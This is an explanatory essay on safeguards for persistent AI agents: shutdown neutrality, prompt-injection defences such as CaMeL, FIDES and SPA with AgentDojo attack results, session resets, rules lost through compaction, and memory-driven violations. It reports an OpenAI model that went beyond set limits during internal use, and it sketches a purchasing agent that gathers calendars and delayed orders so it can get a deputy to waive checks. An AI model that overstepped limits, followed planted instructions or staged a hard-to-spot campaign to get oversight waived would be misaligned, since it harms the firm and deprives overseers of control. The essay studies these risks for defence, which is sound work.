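A reply in the discussion under *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that POST alone doesn't guarantee that an agent's helpers will stop when it does. A neutral agent would create helpers if they improved the work at every run length, and they might carry on after it stopped. The reply adds that exact copies would also be neutral, and that the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing. But a purchasing agent is more likely to hire a cheap model from another company than to copy itself,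 and nobody has trained that model to be neutral.

So far, the language models have only answered questions about shutdown; none has spent days on a job and then faced losing it. Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents that operate computers and websites. *ShutdownMod* (2026), on which Thornley also worked, offers a new test method that could help with part of this. It takes recordings of agents at work and inserts a shutdown request partway through. The agent can check that the request is genuine before deciding whether to stop. This is much closer to real use than a multiple-choice question, but it tests whether an agent obeys a shutdown request, while Neutrality is about what the agent does beforehand to make a shutdown less likely.

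A convincing experiment would run two versions of a capable agent, one trained with DReST and one without, through the same simulated month of purchasing. Both would have a memory file, the ability to hire other agents, and an uncertain end date that they could postpone by neglecting some of their work. The researchers would measure how often each version tried to postpone it and how well each kept the factory supplied. They would then give the DReST version another round of ordinary training, as developers do whenever they update a model, and run the month again to see whether it was still neutral.

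## Restricted interfaces inside a general agent

An agent that accepts being switched off can still do damage beforehand, even without a bad goal, for example by following an instruction that a stranger put in an email. The firm's chain of services is hard to misuse this way, because the invoice reader can pass on only three fields. The purchasing agent uses one model to read suppliers' emails, place orders and make payments, so anything it reads can affect anything it does. Drexler separated services partly to control what each could learn and pass on, and developers have since tried to build similar barriers inside a single agent.

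### Instructions and data in one channel

A language model receives its assignment, its notes and the emails it has opened as one long text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from material to work on. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will process, and the model follows them. The attacker needs only a way to get text in front of the agent, not access to the firm's computers.

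The harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If it can only summarize, the result is a bad summary, but an agent that can make payments can lose money, and one with a mailbox can reveal secrets. A persistent agent is more exposed than a bounded service because it reads more outside text, has more permissions, and may save what it reads and act on it weeks later.

Developers can train a model to ignore such instructions, or use a second model to filter them out. Both methods reduce the number of successful attacks, but they rely on a model recognizing each attack, so they can't guarantee that the next one will fail.

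### One purchase through CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, proposed a system called CaMeL that assumes outside text may fool a model and limits what the fooled model can do. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, trace the idea to a 2023 suggestion by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent between two models. CaMeL has three parts:

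- The planner is a language model that sees the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a program for the whole task and never sees the data that the tools return.
- The reader is a language model that extracts information from untrusted text. It has no tools.
- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks a policy before each action.

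Suppose a buyer at the firm types: "Order 200 valves from our usual supplier if the latest quote is at most 40 euros each, and pay the 10% deposit." The planner writes a program with five steps:

1. Fetch the supplier's latest quote from the mailbox.
2. Have the reader return the unit price as a number.
3. If the price is above 40 euros, notify the clerk and stop. Otherwise, order 200 valves.
4. Look up the supplier's account in the firm's register.
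5. Pay 10% of the total into that account.

The interpreter runs these steps, and the reader finds a price of 38 euros. The order costs 7,600 euros and the deposit is 760 euros. Before paying, the interpreter checks the payment against the firm's policy, which might require that the account number come from the register and that any amount based on outside text stay below 1,000 euros.

| Value | Where it came from | What it can affect |
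|---|---|---|
| 200 valves, limit of 40 euros | The buyer's request | The size of the order and whether to place it |
| Price of 38 euros | The supplier's email, through the reader | Whether to order, and the size of the deposit |
| Deposit of 760 euros | The request and the email | The payment, because it is below 1,000 euros |
| Account number | The firm's register | Where the money goes |

If the email also contains an instruction, the reader may follow it, but it can only return a wrong number. It can't add a payment, change the account or write to anyone. If the planner had written a program that took the account number from the email, the interpreter would have stopped the payment.

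The records follow each value through every calculation. Let S(x) be the set of sources behind a value x, and R(x) the set of people who may receive it. In a simple version, a value z computed from x and y has

S(z) = S(x) ∪ S(y) and R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

The deposit therefore has both the buyer and the email as sources. The rule for recipients protects secrets. If the firm marks its 40-euro limit as internal, the interpreter won't send the supplier anything computed from it. This also blocks a counter-offer of 36 euros, calculated as 90% of the limit, even though the firm would be willing to send it.

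### What outside text can still change

CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add a step to the program, a property security engineers call control-flow integrity. The text can still affect which of the existing steps run, since a price of 41 euros sends the purchase to the clerk and a price of 39 doesn't. It can also be false. A supplier can quote 38 euros by email and later invoice 45 without violating CaMeL's guarantee.

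The policies are meant to deal with false or secret values, and someone has to write them for each tool. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) points out that CaMeL's protection therefore depends on those policies being correct and complete. If a firm forgets to write one for its payment tool, the list of steps is still fixed, but the contents of the email may determine who gets the money.

The tracking also has gaps. Suppose a program sets "discount" to "no", then changes it to "yes" if the supplier's email offers one. When there is no offer, the interpreter never runs the second instruction, so it may treat "no" as trusted even though that value depends on the email. Other researchers found this flaw. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge it, and their extension of CaMeL inherits it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to CaMeL's use of a form of Python, a flexible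 language whose programs are hard to analyse before they run. A stricter language would make the guarantee easier to verify.

Another weakness appears when one agent gives work to another. Suppose the purchasing agent summarizes a supplier's email and includes the summary in a request to a shipping agent. The shipping agent's planner treats the request as coming from its user, so text that the purchasing agent kept away from its own planner reaches the shipping agent's planner as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that this can happen even if both agents use CaMeL. They also prove that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask for, the problem arises in any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data.

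Their remedy is a narrower interface with separate channels for instructions and data. The shipping agent's planner receives the instruction "Send the attached text to the carrier" but not the text. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and it keeps the record of each value's origin when the value passes to the other agent. This resembles the three-field interface between the firm's original services, but the data can be of any kind. The method works for agents arranged as a tree, with requests going down and answers coming back up. Nobody has yet extended the proof to agents that write to shared memory or message one another freely.

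### Results on AgentDojo

The usual test for these defences is AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks involving office work, a chat service, banking and travel. It also has 35 goals that an attacker might pursue by planting text in the data. Researchers measure how many ordinary tasks an agent completes and how often an attack succeeds.

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialized agents under a coordinating agent and ran 949 attacks on each model. Dividing the tools hardly changed the difficulty of the ordinary tasks. They used CaMeL without any data policies, so the results measure the effect of its fixed program alone.

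| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

All the remaining successful attacks came from text passed between agents as an instruction, and the two-channel interface eliminated them. The two strongest models resisted nearly all the attacks without help, but that may not mean better models will make CaMeL unnecessary, because the attacks were a fixed set. The researchers note that in a large competition, attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model tested.

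CaMeL's main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The two-channel interface lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. In some cases, an agent requested readings from one period, received readings from a nearby one, and continued because the program didn't check.

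The strongest models lose less, as better planners seem to foresee more of what a task will need. This is encouraging for people who expect divided systems to stay competitive, but a firm would still notice a loss of 13 points.

Strict data policies can reduce task completion much more. Girrens and Wang built SPA, which fixes the plan in advance, as CaMeL does. They tested it on AgentDojo with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. Without data rules, SPA completed 53% of ordinary tasks, and 0.4% of attacks succeeded. With a rule that untrusted data may not influence sensitive actions, no attacks succeeded, but SPA completed only 29% of tasks. The checks stopped about half of all runs, usually because the plan fed a tool's output into a more sensitive tool.

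On this test, the data rule prevented four attacks out of 949 but eliminated nearly half the agent's useful work. The test probably understates the rule's value, because it relied mainly on planted instructions, which the fixed plan already blocks. But the loss of useful work is real, because agents are meant to act on the information they find. A purchasing agent, for example, can't buy anything if a supplier's quote may never influence an order.

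### When the plan has to change

AgentDojo suits designs that plan everything in advance. By the count in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), only six of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan because of something it reads. *AgentDyn* introduces 60 tasks in online shopping, software projects and daily life that all require this. They take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. Each also includes a helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first.

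CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models tested. GPT-4o completed 53% without a defence, but 38% of attacks on it succeeded. DRIFT, which also makes an initial plan but can approve some departures from it, completed 30% with the same model and let through fewer than 1% of attacks. Some of DRIFT's developers also worked on AgentDyn, so they had some interest in showing the weakness of fixed plans. The zero score is still hard to dismiss, because the tasks require changes to the initial plan and CaMeL's design rules these out.

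The test also included a model that its developers had trained to resist planted instructions. It completed 55% of the tasks, but 9% of attacks on it succeeded. If a persistent agent faces 20 attacks and each independently has a 9% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%. Training preserves the agent's flexibility but lacks the guarantee of a fixed plan, which doesn't weaken with the number of attempts.

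Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, argue that many tasks are more predictable than they look. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner never sees the screen, so it writes a program that repeatedly looks at the screen, checks whether a prediction such as "the login page is open" is true, and follows one of several prepared branches. The programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for CaMeL on AgentDojo. For common problems, such as a missed click, the planner can reuse standard branches in every task.

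This worked better than the AgentDyn result would suggest. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the restriction, the restricted version completed 28% at the first attempt and 57% within five. The second figure assumes that someone can recognize a successful attempt and that the task can be repeated, but a firm can't place the same order five times. The restricted agent also used 1.88 times as many tokens (fragments of text), and developers usually pay by the token.

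The two results are compatible. A planner can prepare for a login page because most shops have one, so some of AgentDyn's tasks might be possible with better branches. It is much harder to prepare for a supplier who replies that the valve is out of production, that the replacement needs a different flange, and that a firm in Poland still has 60 of the old ones. Work that depends on such replies is the hardest to plan in advance and also the hardest to divide into services. If each of six emails could bring any of three kinds of reply, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible sequences. Many would lead to the same next step, which keeps the program shorter, but the planner still has to anticipate all three kinds.

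Developers can let the planner revise its plan without showing it the data. In FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers, the planner chooses one action at a time and sees a placeholder instead of untrusted text. Foerster and colleagues found that this approach completed about as many computer tasks as their version of CaMeL but used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unrestricted agent, because the planner reread the whole history at every step. A planner that sees only "reply from supplier" also can't tell that the valve is out of production unless the model that reads the reply can choose that answer from a list.

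By contrast, the rules in *APPA* (2026) let an agent recover after a blocked action instead of abandoning the job. In tests on a public benchmark and a set of simulated company tasks, the agent completed between 64% and 91% of its work, and no attacks succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. With that many independent runs, the true success rate for attacks of the same kind is probably below about 0.2%. The result applies only to the policies tested and doesn't show how the agent would handle weeks of negotiation.

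### Memory that keeps its labels

AgentDojo carries nothing over from one task to the next, so it can't show what happens when an agent saves outside text and uses it later. Girrens and Wang designed SPA for this case. When a task ends, SPA stores each result with a label recording how far to trust it and how secret it is. At the next request, the planner receives a description such as "invoice from the valve supplier, amount and account number" but not the contents. The interpreter fetches the contents only while running the plan, and they keep their original label.

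At the firm, a payment account that arrived by email on Monday would still count as untrusted on Friday, however many times the agent had copied it between notes. An ordinary memory file does not keep track of where the account came from, because a sentence the agent wrote after reading an email looks just like one it wrote after checking the register.

Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's tasks into conversations of two to five requests to test this memory. When an earlier request had saved what a later one needed, the planner retrieved it 95% of the time without data rules and 90% with them. Hiding the saved contents from the planner therefore does little to stop an agent from finding them later. The test was weaker on security because few of its attacks tried to use stored text against a later request.

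SPA makes a new plan for each request from a person, so the firm's buyer could read Monday's replies and ask for something different on Tuesday. But a persistent agent is supposed to decide for itself what to do on Tuesday. If it writes that day's assignment from what it read on Monday, outside text becomes a trusted instruction, just as it does between two agents. The firm can have a person write or approve each new assignment, or let the agent choose from a list of approved ones, but both options limit how long the agent can work alone.

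### Six patterns and what they forbid

A firm can use simpler barriers for parts of the work. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful effects.

| Pattern | What it forbids | Possible use at the firm | What can still go wrong |
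|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Seeing the results of its actions, or acting outside a fixed list | Choosing which standard reminder to send | It can't handle anything off the list |
| Plan, then execute | Adding steps after reading data | Emailing today's deliveries to the manager | Outside text can change what the email contains |
| Map-reduce | Letting one document affect how the agent reads another | Separate copies of a model each take the price from one quote | A supplier can misstate its own price |
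| Dual LLM | Giving one model both untrusted text and tools | A reader finds an address that the planner uses without seeing it | The reader can return the wrong address |
| Code, then execute | Departing from a program written in advance | The purchase of 200 valves | The program may lack a branch it needs |
| Context minimization | Keeping the original message in view when writing the answer | Turning a supplier's question into a database search, then answering from the result alone | The message can still influence the search |

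CaMeL is an example of the fifth pattern. The third works especially well for comparing quotes. If 40 suppliers send quotes and one includes a planted instruction, the other 39 prices are unaffected, provided that a separate copy of the model reads each quote and may return only a number. With this restriction, the agent loses any useful remarks in the quotes, such as a warning that the price will rise in May.

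Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model. They recommend building agents for particular applications, and a firm that did so would largely return to bounded services. A persistent agent could still use different patterns for different parts of its work, such as map-reduce for quotes and a fixed program for payments. Negotiation could not use the strictest patterns, which is another reason to have separate software handle payments.

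### Permissions for the current step

Under least privilege, an older rule from computer security, a program should have only the access its job requires. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend it for every agent, whatever pattern it follows. For example, an agent should get a tool that only searches for files instead of a general command that can also run programs on them.

The rule that a system should have only the access its job requires is easy to apply to an invoice reader but less useful for an agent that keeps a factory supplied. Over a year, that job requires the mailbox, the order system, the payment software and the supplier register, so the agent would still have access to nearly everything. Developers can recover some of the benefit by granting access for a single step. For example, once an order goes through, the agent could receive permission to pay 760 euros to one account,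 and the permission would expire after the payment.

Least privilege and data-flow rules cover different risks. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out, a sandbox that permits outgoing email can't distinguish an ordinary message from one that contains a secret, while a data-flow rule can check which data went into the message. Least privilege still helps when data-flow tracking misses something, because an agent without permission to make payments can't make them.

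### What companies use

According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), most agents now in use rely on a written warning to the model or a hand-made list of permitted actions. Microsoft gives no count and was announcing its own product, but the claim is plausible because the weak results on open-ended tasks would give companies a reason to avoid anything stricter. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its software for building agents as an experimental feature that developers must switch on.

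These rules are hard to apply to long runs in the released version of FIDES. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats the tool's output as trusted and public. If developers let the main model read untrusted text directly, everything it does for the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless they remove that text. A purchasing agent that read a supplier's email this way would need approval for every protected action until the run ended. By default, FIDES avoids this by hiding the text from the main model, which then has to work from a second model's summaries.

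These labels are so broad partly because it remains difficult to track information precisely through a language model's output, a problem noted in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). If the agent reads nine trusted notes and one outside email and then writes a paragraph, no reliable method shows which sentences depend on the email, so the safe choice is to label the whole paragraph untrusted.

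Labels that are too broad lead to too many requests for approval. If the agent takes 60 protected actions a day and a clerk needs two minutes to check each one properly, the checks take two hours a day. A clerk who finds nothing wrong for a month will probably stop reading the requests carefully. The firm would do better to count the requests during a trial and narrow the rules that cause most of them, for instance by letting a supplier's email set a delivery date but not an account number.

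### A planner with aims of its own

These designs limit what outside text can make an agent do, but they don't make the planner's own goals safe. Girrens and Wang explicitly leave alignment failures out of SPA's scope. If training has taught the planner that waived checks lead to faster invoicing, it can write a program that asks the finance manager for a waiver. The interpreter will run that program because it came from the trusted part of the system.

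Some of the same barriers still help, depending on how the firm words its rules. If the payment policy only forbids account numbers from untrusted sources, a planner could make up a number and write it into the program, and the payment would go through because the number didn't come from outside. A policy that requires the number to come from the firm's register would block the payment, as long as the agent can't edit the register. A fixed ceiling on payments also applies no matter who chose the amount. For a persistent agent, the firm should therefore prefer rules that state what an action must satisfy over rules that only exclude suspicious sources.

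People can also inspect a complete program before it runs, as Foerster and colleagues note. A reviewer can see that the plan includes a message to the finance manager and ask why. This is easier with the five-step valve order than with a program of 40 branches, and a capable planner could make a harmful step look routine. An agent that replans after every email never produces a complete program, so the firm can review only one action at a time.

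## Session resets and safeguards made for short runs

A reviewer who sees one email at a time can't tell whether it belongs to something the agent began weeks ago. The firm's original chain of services didn't have this problem, because each service cleared its memory of one invoice before starting the next. Developers can give a persistent agent a similar property with a session reset, which discards all working memory at the end of a run so that the next run starts from the same known state.

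### What a fresh start gives

Resets keep test results relevant because every run starts from the state that developers tested. If the purchasing agent completes 1,000 test runs without a serious failure, developers can be about 95% confident that its serious failure rate is below 0.3%. That estimate still holds a year later, as long as the model and the kind of work stay the same. But an agent that keeps notes begins its hundredth run from a state nobody has tested. Even with only 50 possible notes, each either in the file or not, there are 2⁵⁰ possible starting states, or about a million billion.

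Errors and planted instructions also disappear with the memory that held them. Suppose one run in a hundred leaves the agent with a false belief, through its own mistake or because of something a stranger wrote in an email. With a reset after every run, the belief affects one run in a hundred. If the agent saves such beliefs and nobody corrects them, the chance that run n is affected is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

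which reaches 63% by the hundredth run and averages 37% over all hundred.

Finally, the agent can't carry a plan from one run to the next unless something outside its working memory, such as its mailbox, stores the plan. A reset doesn't change the model, so the agent may come up with the same bad plan every morning, but it has to start over each time.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that communicated with one another during a test meant to keep them isolated. Developers therefore need to check that runs are separate. They could have one run leave a random code word everywhere it can write, reset the agent, and ask the next run to find the word. Finding it would prove that information had survived the reset, but a failed search would rule out only the places tested.

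Fresh starts can improve the work too. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) compared how 15 models performed when they received a task all at once and when the details arrived over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average in the longer conversations, and models that went wrong didn't recover. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that removing a model's earlier replies from such conversations restored part of the lost performance, because the replies had often confused the model. *ERGO* (2025) describes a system that resets a conversation when the model suddenly becomes less certain, which raised average performance by 56.6% over ordinary conversations. A firm that gives complete instructions at the start would gain less from resets, but in dealings with suppliers the details tend to arrive one message at a time.

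### Why developers drop resets

Anthropic used resets in a system that builds complete software applications. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model tended to finish early as it neared the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. Clearing the window and starting a fresh agent with a handover note solved this, but made the system more complicated, slower and more expensive. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't finish early, so Anthropic removed the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this as an example of how assumptions built into agent software go out of date as models improve.

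The continuous session relied on compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of the history with a summary so the same agent can continue. Isabella He (2026), in *Context engineering*, compares compaction with saving notes to a memory file and clearing old tool results, two other ways to keep an agent going.

Dropping the resets was reasonable, since Anthropic had introduced them to improve performance. But a better model doesn't reduce the safety benefits of starting from a known state. A firm that resets its agent only for performance may stop when the next model arrives, without considering those benefits.

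*Artificial Id* (2026) distinguishes an agent that works for days and then stops from one whose state survives the end of its task and influences later work. It suggests that surviving state could be most valuable where useful work doesn't divide into separate jobs, as in running physical equipment or defending computer networks. The purchasing agent may spend a week on one negotiation and remember the supplier the following year, so it has both long runs and surviving memory. A long run can make the agent follow its instructions less reliably, and surviving memory can bring old information into work where it doesn't belong.

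### Rules that fade during a run

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents still follow a safety rule after an unrelated conversation. In one of its 103 cases, a user asks the agent to back up a data file before deleting it. After 84 messages about Kyoto's writers and American architecture, the user asks the agent to resume the task. Sometimes the user repeats the rule, and sometimes the agent has to recall it. The table shows how often four of the seven models completed the task but broke the rule.

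| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |

Most of these models' failures occurred when the history was long and the user didn't repeat the rule. Either condition alone did little harm. Nobody was trying to mislead the agents, and the long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens, which a purchasing agent could easily exceed in a morning.

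Shen and colleagues also prove that an agent that keeps working will eventually break a rule with probability 1 if each new opportunity to break it carries at least some minimum risk and those minimum risks add up to infinity. A constant risk of 1% meets this condition, and gives a 95% chance of at least one violation in 300 opportunities. If the risk instead halves each time, the agent may never break the rule. Resetting the agent or restating the rule can keep the risk low enough that a violation is no longer certain.

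Compaction, in which software summarizes an agent's history, can remove a rule. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule such as "never send email outside the company", added a long stretch of ordinary work, and then asked for something the rule prohibited. None of the models broke the rule while they could see the full history. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of trials. Chen checked the summaries for five of the models and found no violations when the rule was still there, but a 38% violation rate when it was missing.

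The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials when it used its own summaries but in 53% when a DeepSeek model had written them. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules but by only 6 for general norms such as protecting passwords, probably because models learn general norms in training and can learn a company's rules only from the text they are given.

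Chen deliberately used short summaries, so the 30% figure may be too high for a system that keeps more. Violations fell from 28% with a 15-word summary to 7% with 300 words. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) also finds that summaries drop users' restrictions, and an experiment with an email inbox shows how an agent may then do what the user has forbidden. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) suggests that this happens because a method that selects text for its relevance to the current task will tend to discard a rule that does not come up until the agent is about to break it.

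Long histories can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to requests given to four models. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful requests without filler and about 40% with the most filler, while its success on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell sharply from about 80%, though the paper's abstract and main text disagree about how far. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate. Random filler is not much like the real material an agent accumulates, such as a week of email, but the results show that a refusal rate measured on short requests may not hold in a long run.

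*Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' drift from a user's instructions levelled off as conversations continued, and that reminding them of the goal lowered the level it reached. On Vending-Bench, where agents run a simulated vending-machine business, *The Horizon Gap* reports that capable models made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered, and these failures showed no clear link to the context window filling up. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) therefore treats the number of steps and the amount of text as separate possible causes of decline. A firm that resets its agent only when the window is full may reset it too late.

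### Notes that outlast the run

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, studied what happens when an agent accumulates ordinary memories with no attacker involved. They simulated office assistants at a medical practice and a university registrar, each with about 4,000 interactions, and used real emails from the energy company Enron. After every 200 interactions, they froze the memory and gave the agent the same 40 requests. They counted an unsafe answer as a violation only if the agent answered safely without its memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something stored. Because the requests stayed the same, an increase in violations couldn't come from the work becoming more sensitive.

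Violations generally rose as memory grew. In the two simulated offices, memory systems that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while one that used only recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. The researchers chose requests that had caused a violation in a pilot, so these figures don't predict how often violations would occur in an ordinary office. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. Shuffling the order of the interactions didn't remove the trend, which suggests that it came mainly from the amount of stored material.

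A memory system can also create an error that was in none of its sources. In one example, an assistant read that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. It stored a summary saying that European staff receive between £15,000 and £25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues found a similar trend in agents that work on a user's computer and keep their notes in plain text files. Adding up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes made these agents more likely to expose passwords while doing a routine task. The rate for GPT-5.4 reached 10% (two of 20 tasks) on one platform and 30% (six of 20) on another. The exact rates are uncertain with so few tasks, but violations increased in all seven combinations of model and platform. None of the agents pointed out the problem.

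*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models in a simulated hedge fund were good at sticking to their assigned goal under pressure, but often drifted from it when they received the history of a weaker agent that had done so. A firm that resets its agent and then gives it handover notes with a full account of the previous run may pass on the habits the reset was supposed to remove.

### OpenAI's long-running model

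In July 2026, OpenAI described a model designed to work alone for very long periods. This ability was clearly valuable, as the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about points that lie one unit apart. But during limited internal use, the model sometimes went outside the limits OpenAI had set. OpenAI's existing evaluations, which suited models that work for shorter periods, had missed this behaviour.

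Running more short tests would solve only part of the problem. If an unwanted action is equally likely in every hour of work, 200 one-hour tests reveal about as much as one 200-hour run. But if the action appears only after many hours of failed attempts, a one-hour test always ends too early to catch it.

OpenAI also found that approving actions one by one didn't reveal what a sequence of actions would lead to. The purchasing agent could cause the same problem. On Monday it asks for the managers' holiday calendar to plan deliveries. On Wednesday it collects examples of orders that the checks have delayed. The following week, while the strictest manager is away, it asks her deputy to waive the checks. A clerk could reasonably approve each step, and only someone who saw all three would be likely to object.

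OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring limited access, it turned the incidents into new evaluations and trained the model to retain instructions over long runs, because it had noticed its models getting worse at this. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it until the user has looked at what happened and decided whether to continue. Users can now see more of what the model has done and when the monitor has intervened.

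The instruction training addresses the weakness that Shen and colleagues measured, and a monitor that sees the whole run could catch the holiday-calendar plan. But the evidence that these measures work comes from OpenAI. The company tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more than before and that the actions they missed were low in severity, but it doesn't say how many they missed. It also notes that the model doesn't always attempt the same thing in a replay. Because OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to these incidents, success on them is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a new kind of misbehaviour. The company had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. That is encouraging, but it is a short period for a model whose runs can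 last weeks.

OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Such interruptions are hard to avoid when misbehaviour is rare. If 5 runs in 1,000 go wrong, and a monitor stops all 5 along with 5% of the others, users have to review about 55 runs to find those 5.

### Choosing when to reset

Developers can still reset a persistent agent on a schedule. The main drawback is that each new run has to learn where the last one stopped. Let s be the hours lost at each handover, T the length of a run in hours, and e the number of errors per hour that spoil the rest of the run. If such errors are rare, the share of working time lost is about

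s/T + eT/2

because an error spoils half a run on average. The loss is smallest when T = √(2s/e). With half-hour handovers and one such error per 100 hours, the best run length is 10 hours, and the agent loses 10% of its time. If handing over a difficult negotiation takes two hours, the best length is 20 hours and the loss rises to 20%.

The formula also shows why developers lengthen runs as models improve. A model that makes a quarter as many lasting errors should run twice as long. But the calculation counts only wasted work, so a firm should reset more often if an error could send 50,000 euros to a fraudster.

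The firm can reduce what carries over by replacing the agent's own account with a short form. Software could fill in the open orders and promised delivery dates from the order system, and the agent would add only the next step. This works well for routine purchases. In a negotiation, the form would omit the supplier's tone on the phone, and a buyer who pays for an agent that knows its suppliers would notice.

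Branching is a less drastic option. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) describes software that lets a user explore an idea in a separate copy of a conversation, leaving the original unchanged. In a test with 30 scenarios, branching reduced context by 58.1% and improved response quality by 2.5%. The purchasing agent could use a branch to investigate a foundry, bring back a price and a delivery date, and discard the rest. The main run would continue without a reset, so any error already in it would remain.

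### Memory that people can correct

If the agent's memory is a plain text file, people at the firm can read and edit it, and the agent keeps most of its usefulness. But the 20,000 tokens of notes in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' largest test would take about an hour to read. A clerk could instead review only that week's changes, but might still approve the severance summary because nothing in it looks wrong.

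Notes are easier to check if the software labels each one with its source, its date and the person or company it concerns, much as data-flow rules label each value. The firm could also restrict notes about one supplier to work with that supplier. This would prevent the agent from quoting one supplier's confidential price to another, but the agent would also not notice if two suppliers used the same bank account.

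Another option is to check what the agent retrieves before it answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that does this, and it identified 97% of the violations in the medical practice and 98% at the registrar. Its other scores imply that roughly half its warnings were false. A false alarm does little harm where a warning only makes the agent answer without the suspect note.

The firm's rules shouldn't depend on the agent's memory. Chen prevented every violation in the main experiment by reinserting the rule after each summary, which took about 47 tokens. Shen and colleagues built a guard that stores a safety rule when the user first gives it, repeats it when a related task comes up, and checks each proposed action against it. With the guard, GPT-5.5 no longer broke any rules in the long-history test, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 76% to 94%. A general reminder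 to follow earlier rules lowered Qwen3.5-4B's violation rate only from 31% to 28%, while the guard lowered it to 2%.

Every rule in this test required one action before another, such as a backup before a deletion. Software can check such rules exactly. It would have much more trouble checking a rule like "treat small suppliers fairly", which the firm would have to leave to the model or to a person.

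### Permissions that expire

An agent may remember a permission long after the reason for it has passed. Suppose a machine breaks down in March, and the finance manager raises the purchasing agent's payment limit to 20,000 euros for a week. The agent saves this in its notes, and a later summary leaves out "for a week". If the payment software itself restores the old limit after seven days, a large order in June will fail even if the agent's notes still show the higher limit, and the agent will have to ask again.

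Letting permissions expire doesn't interrupt the agent's work or memory as long as someone renews the ones it still needs. If the agent has twelve permissions and a clerk takes three minutes to review each, renewing them weekly takes 36 minutes a week, and renewing them every working day takes three hours. It makes more sense to set each permission's period by the harm it could do. Permission to read delivery dates could last a year, and permission to add a bank account could last an hour.

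The agent shouldn't be able to renew its own permissions, since it could then keep them indefinitely. If permissions expire over a weekend, an agent that buys parts can usually wait until Monday for a renewal, but one that keeps a cold store running needs a person on call or a small set of emergency permissions that don't expire.

### Work that waits for review

At a checkpoint, the agent stops and resumes only after someone has reviewed its work. OpenAI's monitor creates checkpoints when it detects a possible problem. A firm can also schedule them, so that someone reviews the work even if the monitor detects nothing. The reviewer would look at the orders and promises the agent has made, the changes to its notes, and what it plans to do next.

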